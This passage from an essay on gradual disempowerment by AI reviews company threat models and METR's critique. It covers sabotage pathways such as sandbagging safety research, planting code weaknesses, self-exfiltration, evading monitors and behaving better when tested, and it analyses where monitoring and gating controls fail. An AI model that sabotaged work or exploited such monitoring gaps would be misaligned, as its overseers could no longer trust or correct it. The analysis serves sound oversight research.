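People can have power without being needed as workers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes placing AI agents inside a new kind of corporation, considers whether its plan would speed up gradual disempowerment. It answers that people could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could redistribute income to those who lost their jobs.

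*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) makes the same kind of argument about owners. If AI systems do the work but earn no wages, all the income goes to the humans who own the capital, and they could use AI advisers to invest it. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson also argues that people with money will still decide which films, songs and articles succeed, even if AI produces most of them.

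One reply is that votes and property work only if other institutions respect them. A share certificate is worth little without courts and police to enforce it. Today, someone who loses their savings can usually earn more, but someone living entirely on investments couldn't if nobody needed their labour. Culture also shapes what people want, so an audience that grew up with AI-made entertainment might spend its money on more of it.

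A legal title can also outlast the power that came with it. The British government still acts in the king's name, although the king decides almost nothing. The analogy is limited, though, because English kings did not lose their power without a fight. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed in 1649, and his son James II lost the throne in a revolution. This history suggests that people notice when they are losing power and fight back.

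Davidson's objection succeeds against the claim that everyone would lose influence, but it offers much less reassurance to people who own little, since they could lose influence in either case. He accepts that AI could concentrate wealth and power in a small group, because states would have less reason to care about everyone else. He sees this as a risk of some people dominating others, and thinks the paper gives little reason to believe that the heads of governments and AI companies would lose control too.

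The economist Roger Myerson (2026) warns in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that higher productivity from AI could concentrate global power and undermine vital political institutions unless societies reinforce their local foundations. He calls all current predictions about AI's disruptive social effects "informed speculation".

### Could states agree to hold back?

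Premise 3 depends on competition. A company that keeps its human staff may go bankrupt, and a country that keeps slow human officials may fall behind its rivals. Davidson replies that only a few states and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people would need to agree. They deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AI could warn them where they were heading.

A simple game shows when this would work. Two states each gain 3 a year if both keep people in charge of important decisions. A state that secretly automates them gains 5 in the first year, but then its rival does the same and both get 1 a year from then on. Let δ be the value a state places on next year's gains compared with this year's. Holding back is worthwhile if

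3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.5.

A state that values next year at least half as much as this year should therefore keep the agreement. But this calculation assumes that the rival discovers a violation within a year and can respond. If a one-year lead gave a state lasting military superiority, its rival could not punish it afterwards. Agreement is also harder if each state can hide how much it has automated.

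Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, whereas an AI takeover or a coup might not. This is a good reason to think society would correct many of the early mistakes. It is less reassuring if Christiano is right that rising prosperity hides the problem, or if the institutions that would have to respond are themselves losing their independence.

### What well-aligned AI would change

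Keeping people in every role would also have drawbacks. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, notes that research since the 1950s has found that statistical predictions can beat human judgement in some fields, and wants people to benefit from them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about even without direct control over AI systems. For instance, a patient who doesn't understand a surgeon's technique still gets what they want if the operation succeeds.

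AI could even increase ordinary people's influence. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Like Shulman, he thinks a middling level of alignment may not last, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Those systems would either largely solve it or be so badly misaligned that the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

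How much influence people keep depends largely on whom AI is aligned with. An AI might perfectly serve the tax office or company that uses it. If those institutions no longer need citizens, obedient AI would make them better at pursuing goals that exclude citizens' interests. A personal AI would help people argue with the tax office only if the office had some reason to listen.

Davidson also tries to make the best case for the hypothesis. In his scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies. Customers prefer products that flatter them and play down distant risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. A shrinking minority still pay for truthful AI, and others take their warnings as an insult. Davidson finds this more convincing than he expected. Even so, he guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration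 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This estimate comes from notes he describes as very rough, and nobody has data that could confirm it.

### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out resistance. In these accounts, he argues, each loss leads to further losses while the public mostly looks on. People have often organised against disruptive technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on AI.

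The disagreement is partly about the size of a feedback effect. Suppose every loss of influence leads to a further loss *k* times as large. If *k* is less than 1, the losses add up to 1/(1 − *k*) times the first one. At *k* = 0.5, the total is twice the first loss, and at *k* = 0.9 it is ten times. If *k* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something stops it. Lobbying by AI companies would raise *k*, while strikes, protests and new laws would lower it. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that losses reinforce each other, but this alone doesn't show that *k* is at least 1. Nobody has measured *k*, and it would probably change over time.

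Resistance doesn't always succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and if premise 2 is right, employers will need workers less. People would therefore have the best chance of stopping the process while companies and governments still depended on them.

Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has strong worker protection, China's government controls both companies and public debate, and the United States regulates AI lightly. A loss of human influence in one of them need not become global. Competition might put the more cautious countries at a disadvantage, but researchers can observe whether it does.

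Jedlička's "social singularity" is a sharp change in society that happens because people expect AI to transform the world, possibly before AI does so. A warning could then prove false because it prompted people to act. Some warnings are already reaching a wide audience. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* (2026) quotes a researcher who calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". Jedlička doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment. He thinks it could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

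### What the evidence shows by late 2026

No study has measured a society-wide loss of human influence to AI. The evidence for it is a plausible mechanism, historical comparisons and small pieces of the process, such as the decline of human code review at one company. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports an MIT study of more than 20 companies where employees were moving into supervisory roles, but describes the wider loss of influence as a possible future, "not a measured outcome". Supervisory roles may give workers more control over what their company does, or leave them approving work they no longer understand.

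Figures on how much people use AI don't by themselves show how much influence people have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that a programmer who has AI write all their code hasn't necessarily lost any important kind of power. It suggests combining usage figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job.

The hypothesis would be untestable if its supporters treated both calm and unrest as evidence for it, so each premise needs observations that could count against it.

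| Premise | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people because they need them | Governments respond less to voters as wages provide less of their revenue | Governments that live on AI profits remain as responsive as before |
| AI removes the need for people | Wages and employment fall across most occupations | People move into new work and keep their bargaining power |
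| Competition punishes restraint | Cautious countries fall behind and drop their rules | Cautious countries keep their rules and prosper |
| Losses reinforce each other | Companies that replace workers also win weaker labour laws | Job losses lead to stronger protection |
| The loss is irreversible | Institutions can't take decisions back from AI when they try | They take decisions back without great cost |

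Researchers could test the last premise while the stakes are still small. A public agency could switch off its AI for a week and see whether its staff can do the work. If they can do it easily, that would be evidence that the change is reversible in that agency. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an organization can depend on a technology without being controlled by it, as hospitals depend on electricity.

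### Why a checkpoint has nothing to block

People take most of the steps towards gradual disempowerment, and checks on AI actions don't cover what people do. A manager buys software instead of hiring, a minister accepts a draft law that an AI wrote, and a family chooses an AI tutor. These decisions are lawful and often sensible. The agents then do the work people asked for, so even a perfect record of their actions might contain nothing to refuse.

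As with persuasive conversations, stopping one decision to replace workers with AI would change very little. If one company keeps its accountants, its competitors can still replace theirs, so a law would have to limit all the companies at once.

Vredenburgh explains why even cautious governments may not pass such a law. The precautionary principle requires decision-makers to avoid policies that carry a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm, but it doesn't specify how many decisions to judge together. Suppose a government forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and 1,000 separate uses of AI each carry an independent chance of 0.01%. Each use would be allowed, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, far over the limit.

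The government would reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it judged the uses one by one or all together. Each use on its own offers clear benefits and almost no risk, so the principle would probably support going ahead. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will judge them together, given how they have responded to climate change.

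## Which routes published threat models cover

Governments may never judge the many uses of AI together, but the companies that build the models could do some of this. Several of them publish threat models, which describe who or what could cause a harm, by which route, and which defences could prevent it. The routes a company lists affect what it monitors and assesses. Anthropic, for example, has its monitors look for anything that contributes to one of eight listed routes to catastrophe. Staff may still notice a harm that isn't on the list, but the company doesn't have to estimate how likely that harm is.

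### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) is a voluntary framework for "managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". Anthropic uses "catastrophic risks" to mean the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy requires regular risk reports.

The first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and covered four dangers. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk of its models helping someone make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

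The sabotage section comes closest to covering the harms that checks on single actions miss. It concerns a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic describes eight pathways and estimates how often the model would have to misbehave in each. It also rates how much protection comes from monitoring and from evidence that the model has no tendency to behave this way.

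The evaluator METR examined a nearly identical standalone version of this section. For each pathway, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a verdict on Anthropic's claim that the pathway adds little risk. The table lists those verdicts alongside Anthropic's ratings.

| Pathway | Misbehaviour needed | Protection from lack of propensity | Protection from monitoring | METR's verdict |
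|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underperforming throughout safety research | Frequent | Strong | Weak | Mostly agrees |
| Sabotaging selected safety research | Rare | Moderate | Moderate | Agrees |
| Planting weaknesses in code for later models to use | Rare | Moderate | Moderate | Agrees |
| Corrupting later models' training data | Moderately frequent | Strong | Moderate | Mostly agrees |
| Copying itself to outside computers | Rare | Moderate | Moderate | Agrees |
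| Running unmonitored inside Anthropic | Moderately frequent | Moderate | Weak | Agrees |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varies | Moderate | Moderate | Agrees |
| Skewing decisions in major governments | Frequent | Strong | Weak | Mostly agrees |

### Two pathways without a decisive action

A model that copied itself to an outside server would have to take a few highly suspicious actions, and a checkpoint could block them. A checkpoint would have much less evidence to act on in the first and last pathways in the table.

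A model that underperforms on safety research does slightly worse work than it could. It might make more errors or spend longer on ideas that lead nowhere, as honest researchers sometimes do. Suppose 10 in 100 pieces of an honest model's work contain a serious fault, and the number rises to 15. A reviewer who finds all 15 can't tell which five are extra. They can detect the change only from the overall rate, and only if they know what it should have been. Anthropic is "not confident" that it could detect the problem from poor results in one area, because research areas differ so much in difficulty.

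In February, people still took part in all critical research and reviewed it. Anthropic therefore thought selective underperformance was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. The company expected human involvement to provide less protection as it automated more of its safety research.

In the government pathway, a model helps to decide which information and ideas reach officials, and uses that position to further its own interests. Every briefing could be accurate, as in the example of the chatbot that mentioned only facts in favour of selling a town's waterworks. The effect would build up over many exchanges with decision-makers and their advisers. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that governments adopt new technology slowly, but acknowledged that it sees little of how they use its models.

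Monitoring is weak in both cases because repeated chances to catch a model help only if its attempts at sabotage are recognisable when someone looks at them. Anthropic argues that a handful of unambiguous detections could lead it to withdraw or restrict a model. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of recognising each attempt, the chance that it recognises at least one of 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so a model that misbehaves often should get caught. But a monitor could read every piece of mediocre research and find no sign of sabotage.

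A model that underperforms might reveal this in its written reasoning. Anthropic thinks this is fairly likely if the model underperforms regularly, but accepts that a model could underperform without writing anything about it. The company therefore relies mainly on an argument about the model's propensity to misbehave. A model would need a persistent goal to misbehave often and in many settings, and Anthropic's tests for such goals found none.

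### METR's doubts about the evidence

METR agreed in March 2026 that the overall risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence was based partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR found "significant issues" with Anthropic's reasoning on three pathways: underperformance in safety research, corrupted training data and skewed government decisions. These are the only three for which Anthropic rates lack of propensity as strong protection. The overlap is probably due to METR's main disagreement, which is about how well Anthropic's tests detect bad propensities. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. METR also knew of some low-severity misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed.

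If the tests are less sensitive than Anthropic believes, Anthropic loses its main defence against the two pathways without a decisive action, and monitoring is too weak to replace it. METR still mostly agreed that each of the three pathways adds little risk, but it objected to the strength of the argument.

METR's other major objection was that the evidence about what the model could do unaided came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools, and none thought it could.

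### Honest mistakes and misuse

In February, Anthropic's threat model for sabotage still included AI models that make "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written in April for a model called Claude Mythos Preview, excludes such mistakes: "This threat model does not cover risks from 'honest mistakes' or intentional misuse." It still covers harmful side effects of a misaligned action, meaning one that goes against the principles Anthropic has set for Claude or is otherwise plainly undesirable.

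The April update also considered only six pathways. Anthropic left out the two that concern other AI developers and governments because it had released the model only to a small group of customers. It rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Treating honest mistakes separately makes some sense, because tests for hidden goals don't measure how often a model with no bad goal misreads a document. Better training or ordinary quality control may be the right remedy. But excluding these mistakes from a threat model removes many of the cases in which permitted steps add up to a violation. No component had a bad goal, for example, when the insurer issued a quote without the manager's review its rules required. Anthropic's strongest argument, that frequent misbehaviour needs a persistent goal, doesn't apply to such harms.

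Mistakes can also lead to misalignment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relays AI researcher Nate Soares's point that even an AI that is not misaligned could, through carelessness, start misaligned helper agents or train a misaligned new model.

Anthropic (2025) had already excluded misuse in a pilot report on an earlier model, which set aside threats in which human intent is central, along with sycophancy. The risk reports do cover people who use AI to make chemical or biological weapons. But someone who uses an agent to compile profiles of thousands of people, or to run a propaganda campaign, falls outside both the sabotage and the weapons threat models.

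Anthropic deals with those users through its usage rules and its investigators. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) includes cases involving state propaganda institutions and commercial spyware vendors. The company chose them as the most notable and novel it had found, so they show that such misuse happens, but not how common it is or what its combined effect is.

### What changed in August 2026

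The August risk report restored the two missing pathways but still excluded honest mistakes. It also raised the overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. As recently as 25 June, Anthropic (2026) had corrected the alignment risk in the summary of its safety document for Claude Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low".

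Break-ins usually involve plainly unauthorised acts, so the higher rating is weak evidence about the slower routes. Mowshowitz accepts that the risk is at least low and leans towards calling it medium.

His commentary also points to a gap in Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude. He says the company skips any step in which the model doesn't use a tool, because it assumes such a step can't be dangerous. But a message that persuades an employee to overlook a problem may involve no tool use. In February, Anthropic itself had said this kind of persuasion could help a model sabotage research or hide weaknesses in code.

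Code review may also have changed. In February, Anthropic listed mandatory human code review as one of its safeguards, along with an AI review that could comment but not block. Mowshowitz infers from the August report that people no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews. If he is right, within about six months Anthropic relaxed a human check that its earlier argument had partly relied on. The AI reviewer may well catch more faults than people do, as the classifier did in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, but this would still be an organisational change inside the company that wrote the threat model.

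Anthropic's February report ends its sabotage section with circumstances that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One is that a model does nearly all the important work in a critical safety or security function, and no human expert regularly reviews it in enough depth. Another is that fewer than 25 technical staff can see how the model behaves in a deployment covered by one of the pathways. A third is credible evidence that a major government that uses Claude has let an AI system heavily influence its high-stakes decisions. These are unusually concrete warning signs of slow change, although only the one about staff includes a number.

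### Are eight pathways enough?

Anthropic claims that the eight pathways on its list, together with others that "deal with similar risk factors and are addressed by similar mitigations", make up the vast majority of the relevant risk, though it doesn't claim that the list is complete. METR accepted in March that low risk on all eight would indicate low sabotage risk overall.

Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that a company that lists eight dangers and then builds defences against them has shown only that it can handle dangers it thought of. He says the list would give much evidence about unexpected dangers only if the company had built its defences without having seen it.

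METR's view is reasonable for sabotage, since a model trying to cause harm in a ninth way would probably still need a persistent goal and would still face the same monitors. The argument doesn't extend to harms that need no such goal. If staff lose the skill to review code because the AI's work is usually good, there is no harmful goal for the alignment tests to detect and no sabotage for the monitors to catch.

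### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

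The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Gradual harms can't easily meet the last condition. A slow shift in beliefs, for example, isn't instantaneous, and it is hard to show in advance that it will be irreversible. OpenAI also keeps a second list of less developed research topics, one of which is models that undermine their own safeguards, including over time.

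In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. A model reaches the new level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions with them, and severe harm would likely result.

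Experiments have shown that AI can persuade people, and a company can run similar ones before it releases a model. These experiments measure the model's ability to persuade, but not how many people will ask it for advice or how much those people will depend on it after two years.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that companies must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. It mentions persuasion as well as deception, and highlights influence over several exchanges.

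Companies that follow the code must also look for further risks. The code's examples include risks to privacy, democratic processes and economic security, and risks from concentration of power. The code is therefore the broadest of the documents, but each company is the first to judge which of these risks its model poses.

### Coverage of each route

In the table, "covered" means a document requires someone to assess the route in roughly the form described earlier. "Partly" means the document includes only some versions of the route, or mentions it without always requiring an assessment.

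| Route | Anthropic (July and August 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | EU code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation of permitted steps | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Information gathering | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Persuasion | Partly | Absent | Partly | Covered |
| Organisational change | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Gradual loss of influence across society | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |

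All four documents cover accumulation when a model is working against its overseers. Anthropic includes widespread underperformance, and OpenAI includes the gradual weakening of safeguards. The other two describe the danger by its result, a loss of human control, which many small steps could cause. Anthropic also considers accumulation in training data, where each example looks harmless but the whole set teaches a model to misbehave, though it expects this to be less severe. None of the four clearly covers the insurer's case, in which every component does its job.

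Anthropic is rated "absent" for information gathering because its risk reports don't estimate how likely mass domestic surveillance is or how well the company could detect it. Anthropic mentions surveillance mainly as something an authoritarian government could do after taking a commanding lead in AI. The company did give up military contracts rather than allow mass domestic surveillance, which shows how seriously it takes the harm, but that refusal was a condition it placed on a customer.

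Anthropic's threat model for persuasion includes skewed advice to governments but leaves out influence on the public. Google DeepMind's includes influence on the public, but only when someone misuses the model and the harm is severe, so it would probably miss people who come to depend on advice that is usually good. The EU code's definition would probably miss them too, because the word "strategic" implies a purpose. The code gets the higher mark because it explicitly mentions persuasion and also calls for companies to consider effects on public mental health and democracy.

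Anthropic is rated "partly" for organisational change because of the warning signs in the February report. The EU code has the same rating because companies must consider the level of human oversight as a source of risk, though they don't have to measure whether that oversight is getting worse.

The most debatable cell is Anthropic's "absent" for society as a whole. Its threat model for automated research concerns "major, enduring changes in the global balance of power", and even humanity possibly losing control over civilisation. But Anthropic expects these to follow from very rapid technical progress or from AI with dangerous goals. Gradual disempowerment could happen without either, because people could lose influence to obedient AI at the present pace of progress.

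In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objects that Anthropic's argument about that threat model overlooks the possibility that AI will speed up research substantially before it can automate all of it. Under the July version of its policy, Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. This measures technical progress but not how much say people still have.

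### Reasons to leave a route out

A threat model that covered everything would be of little use. Anthropic says it would rather study a few risks well than many superficially, and its criteria for choosing which risks to study are sensible. It looks for risks with large and likely damage, a clear role for AI and some historical support. It also gives priority to threats that come with little warning, since those have to be prevented in advance.

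A single company also controls only a small part of what happens to society. Anthropic makes this argument about catastrophic risk in general, saying that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is even stronger for gradual disempowerment, because employers, government ministers and families make most of the decisions.

Thresholds also need something that a company can test. Anthropic watches for automated research in AI before fields such as energy or weapons, partly because AI research is "more tractable to assess". A developer can measure in a few weeks whether a model solves research problems, but not whether a country's voters will be less independent in five years. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, short tests of individual models may also miss behaviour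 that appears only after repeated interactions.

Many countries already have laws on privacy, elections, consumer protection and employment that apply to some of these harms. Elected governments also have a better claim than AI companies to decide how much automation a society should accept. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in separate documents, and its other concerns in its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society.

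### A route that nobody owns

These are good reasons for a company not to take sole responsibility for a route, but weaker reasons for leaving it out of its threat model, because the company may have the only records anyone could use to measure it. Anthropic could look for signs of distorted beliefs in real conversations because it runs the service, whereas Velez and colleagues had to build their own chatbot platform.

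Other authorities see even less. An election regulator can inspect a campaign's advertisements but not what a chatbot tells millions of people in private. A privacy regulator can investigate a data breach, but an agent that reads public pages and draws conclusions from them may not have breached anything. If the companies leave persuasion to regulators who have no data on it, no one monitors that route.

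Prioritising threats that come with little warning has a similar weakness. Gradual harms rank lower because they seem to leave plenty of time to respond, but a slow change gives a warning only if someone is measuring it. The software company that He and colleagues studied could see that human review was declining because its systems had recorded every review. Most organisations have no comparable record of how well their staff could still do the work without AI.

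A company can make a useful estimate of risk even though its own influence is limited. For the dangers it has chosen to cover, Anthropic already considers both how much its models add to the risk from everyone else's and what the risk would be if every AI developer had similar models and practices. The second estimate largely avoids the mistake of judging many small contributions one at a time. Anthropic could make the same estimate for persuasion or dependence, although the result would be much less certain.

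That uncertainty is the best remaining argument for leaving these routes out, because a "low" rating for something nobody can measure could reassure people without good reason. The existing ratings already depend heavily on trust. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance centre GovAI, welcomes the risk reports for making the company more transparent but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Rather than omit a route or rate it "low", a company could list it as unrated and say what evidence it lacks.

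Anthropic mentions that it studies several of these harms outside its risk reports, including sycophancy, the encouragement of users' delusions and AI's effects on jobs. This research can change how the company trains its models, and outsiders can use what it publishes. But the misalignment rating covers only catastrophic harm from misaligned models, so Anthropic could find that millions of users had become dependent on Claude and still rate misalignment risk "low".

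## Controls on histories, totals and outcomes

Someone has to collect evidence of a slow harm before a company can rate it. If the harm shows in one run's record, a program that keeps a history may be enough. Otherwise someone has to compare runs, or test and survey the people affected, which usually costs more and takes longer.

### Totals and recounts within one run

The simplest control is a counter. Ray gives the example of an assistant that may send each recipient only a limited amount of money per day. The gate keeps a separate total for each recipient and date, and refuses any transfer that would take that total over the cap. Suppose the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent a plumber $450 today. The gate refuses another $60 for the plumber but allows $60 for an electrician. The gate has to take the date from a clock that the assistant can't change, or the assistant could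 start a fresh total by changing the date.

Counters like this need little storage, and developers have begun to build them into agent tools. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes ToolFence, which keeps an agent's calls within assigned budgets, and VIGIL, which checks the order of calls and how values pass between them. Such tools cover only the calls they observe, so a payment made through another program doesn't add to the total.

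A counter also fails if earlier steps have altered what it counts. Kurady and colleagues propose that the final check recount from the original records, using the policy's own definitions. In the insurer's case, where four exceptions were reduced to one, the check would start from the four that the first component found and assess whether each removal was justified.

The right repair depends on why the existing check missed the violation.

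| Why the check missed it | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The total changed after the check | Move the check, or repeat it just before the decision takes effect | Compare past losses with the $250,000 limit once every document is in |
| No check covered the total | Add one | Keep a daily total of the purchasing agent's spending |
| Earlier steps had altered the number | Let the check read the evidence behind the number | Recount the exceptions from the original findings |
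| Summaries had dropped important facts | Go back to the original file | Decide the case again from the full application |

Moving a check to the end is easy when only one number matters, but an insurer may settle a customer's losses, premium and total exposure at different stages. Kurady and colleagues argue that no single position is late enough for all three. A check just before the insurer issues the policy could be late enough, but it would need access to every total and every rule, which would make it a trace-level monitor.

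Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that the last repair in the table, deciding a case again from the full file, can cost nearly as much as not automating the decision. Longer summaries would be cheaper, but the paper cites Lee and colleagues' finding that extra length barely reduced the number of changed decisions. An insurer could instead decide a random sample of cases twice, once from the summary and once from the full file. This would show how often summaries change the outcome, but it would not catch every case where they do.

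Recounting works best when the question is arithmetic. Deciding whether an exception is "material" takes judgement. If a language model does the recount and is similar to the one that made the original choice, it may repeat the mistake and report no problem.

Ray proves that when a gate with an imperfect judge makes the best possible use of the information it has, it can miss fewer violations only by blocking more harmless actions. More information can improve this trade-off. Blocking also changes what the agent tries next, so a company has to run the agent with the gate in place to learn how well the gate will work. Replaying old runs recorded without it isn't enough.

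### When one gate undoes another's check

Several gates can each work correctly and still let a violation through if one of them changes the action after another has approved it. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated purchasing system that uses real retail data and no AI model. One gate limits the size of an order, another checks the remaining budget, and a third checks the evidence behind the order. If the evidence gate finds a bad price, it can substitute a stored price and let the order continue.

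In one case, the order came to 31.06 at the bad price and 40.02 at the corrected one, and the limit was 35.54. When the system ran each gate once on the original order, the size gate approved 31.06, and the system then placed the order for 40.02. In one simulation of 10,164 decisions, the system placed 239 over-limit orders this way. Besanson deliberately set the limits between the two totals, so the 239 doesn't show how common the problem is in real companies.

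The remedy is to make the corrections, then rerun every gate on the order the system will actually place. This requires a second round of checks, but no executed order broke any gate's rule in 30 simulations.

The order of corrections can matter too. Suppose an agent wants to buy 10 units and has a budget of $100. The recorded price is $8, but the true price is $12. If the evidence gate corrects the price first, the purchase costs $120, and the budget gate cuts it to 8 units for $96. If the budget gate runs first, it approves the purchase at $80, and the price correction then raises the cost to $120. Besanson tried both orders on 243 combinations of quantities, prices and budgets, and the results differed in 86. A fixed order solves the problem for these two corrections. With three or more, one correction can make another necessary again, and Besanson offers no general guarantee that the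 process will end.

A gate that stores earlier values can also store a bad one. Besanson's evidence gate kept the last price it had accepted and used it for later corrections. If the gate accepted a wrong but plausible price, it would apply that price to other orders. In the daily purchasing simulation, this caused an average of 14.7 bad corrections per run. Requiring three consistent prices in a row before relying on one reduced the average to 0.2, although the gate would then take longer to register a real price change.

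Companies can also weaken their gates by adding up scores. Suppose three gates each give an action 1 point for approval and 0 for refusal, and the action needs 2 points to go ahead. Two approvals then let the action through even if the third gate refuses it. If each gate enforces a hard limit, a single refusal must stop the action.

### Comparing runs and limiting what the agent knows

An auditor can look for leaks like the scheduling assistant's by changing only the private reason between runs and comparing the offers. The auditor also has to check that the agent usually shares a slot, because an agent that refuses every request leaks nothing, and the auditor learns little about how it behaves when it helps.

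The main drawback is the number of trials needed. If an agent shows no leaks in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its leak rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For the 80 scheduling trials by Pandey and colleagues, the limit was 3.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a planted instruction to forward information in all ten of their trials, but with so few trials the limit was 26%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an auditor would need about 3,000 trials without a leak, and might have to repeat them for each new model.

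Giving the agent less information can prevent the leak without any comparison. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes that an agent receive only what its task requires. For example, an agent diagnosing a slow computer system sees nearby connections and the state of the machines, but not sensitive data from elsewhere in the system. Someone still has to decide in advance what the task requires, and the agent does worse work if they allow too little. Even a short list of permitted facts may reveal a secret when the agent combines them.

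### Detecting a small shift across many actions

An agent's behaviour can shift so slightly that no single action looks unusual. Suppose a company scores how strongly each of an agent's recommendations favours one supplier. The scores normally follow a bell curve around a known baseline. Then the agent changes, and every score rises by 0.1 standard deviations.

An alarm that fires when a single score is more than three standard deviations above the baseline used to fire for 0.13% of actions and now fires for 0.19%. Over 900 actions, that is about 1.7 alarms instead of 1.2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

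A shift is much easier to detect in the average of many actions than in a single action, because random variation partly cancels out. The standard error, which measures how much an average varies by chance, is 1/√*n* standard deviations for *n* independent actions. For 900 actions it is 1/30 of a standard deviation, so a shift of 0.1 standard deviations puts the expected average three standard errors above the baseline.

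Even then, an alarm set at three standard errors fires only half the time, because the observed average is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. Averaging over more actions makes detection more reliable.

| Actions averaged | Shift in standard errors | Chance that the alarm fires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.19% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 900 | 3 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 4 | 84% |
| 2,500 | 5 | 98% |

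The same method could help detect an AI that deliberately underperforms in safety research. If the company knows that 10% of the work is normally faulty and the share rises to 15%, the expected rate is three standard errors above the baseline after 324 pieces of work.

This calculation assumes that the scores are independent. If they all depend partly on the same customers or the same week's news, they rise and fall together. With a correlation of only 0.01 between every pair of scores, the standard error for 900 actions is √((1 + 899 × 0.01)/900), or about 0.105, which is larger than the shift. Collecting more actions of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because the standard error never falls below 0.1.

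The baseline also has to stay fixed. Suppose the scores drift by 0.01 standard deviations a month. A company that compares each month with the one before would need 180,000 actions a month for that difference to equal three standard errors. If it kept the original baseline, the gap would reach 0.1 standard deviations after ten months. NASA's reviewers departed from their baseline when they compared new O-ring damage with damage they had already accepted. But a fixed baseline can go out of date if customers or suppliers change for ordinary reasons.

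Finally, the company has to use measures that match the harm it is checking for. Scores for supplier bias may reveal that the agent favours one supplier, but they don't measure whether the staff could still choose a supplier without the agent.

### Measuring the people affected

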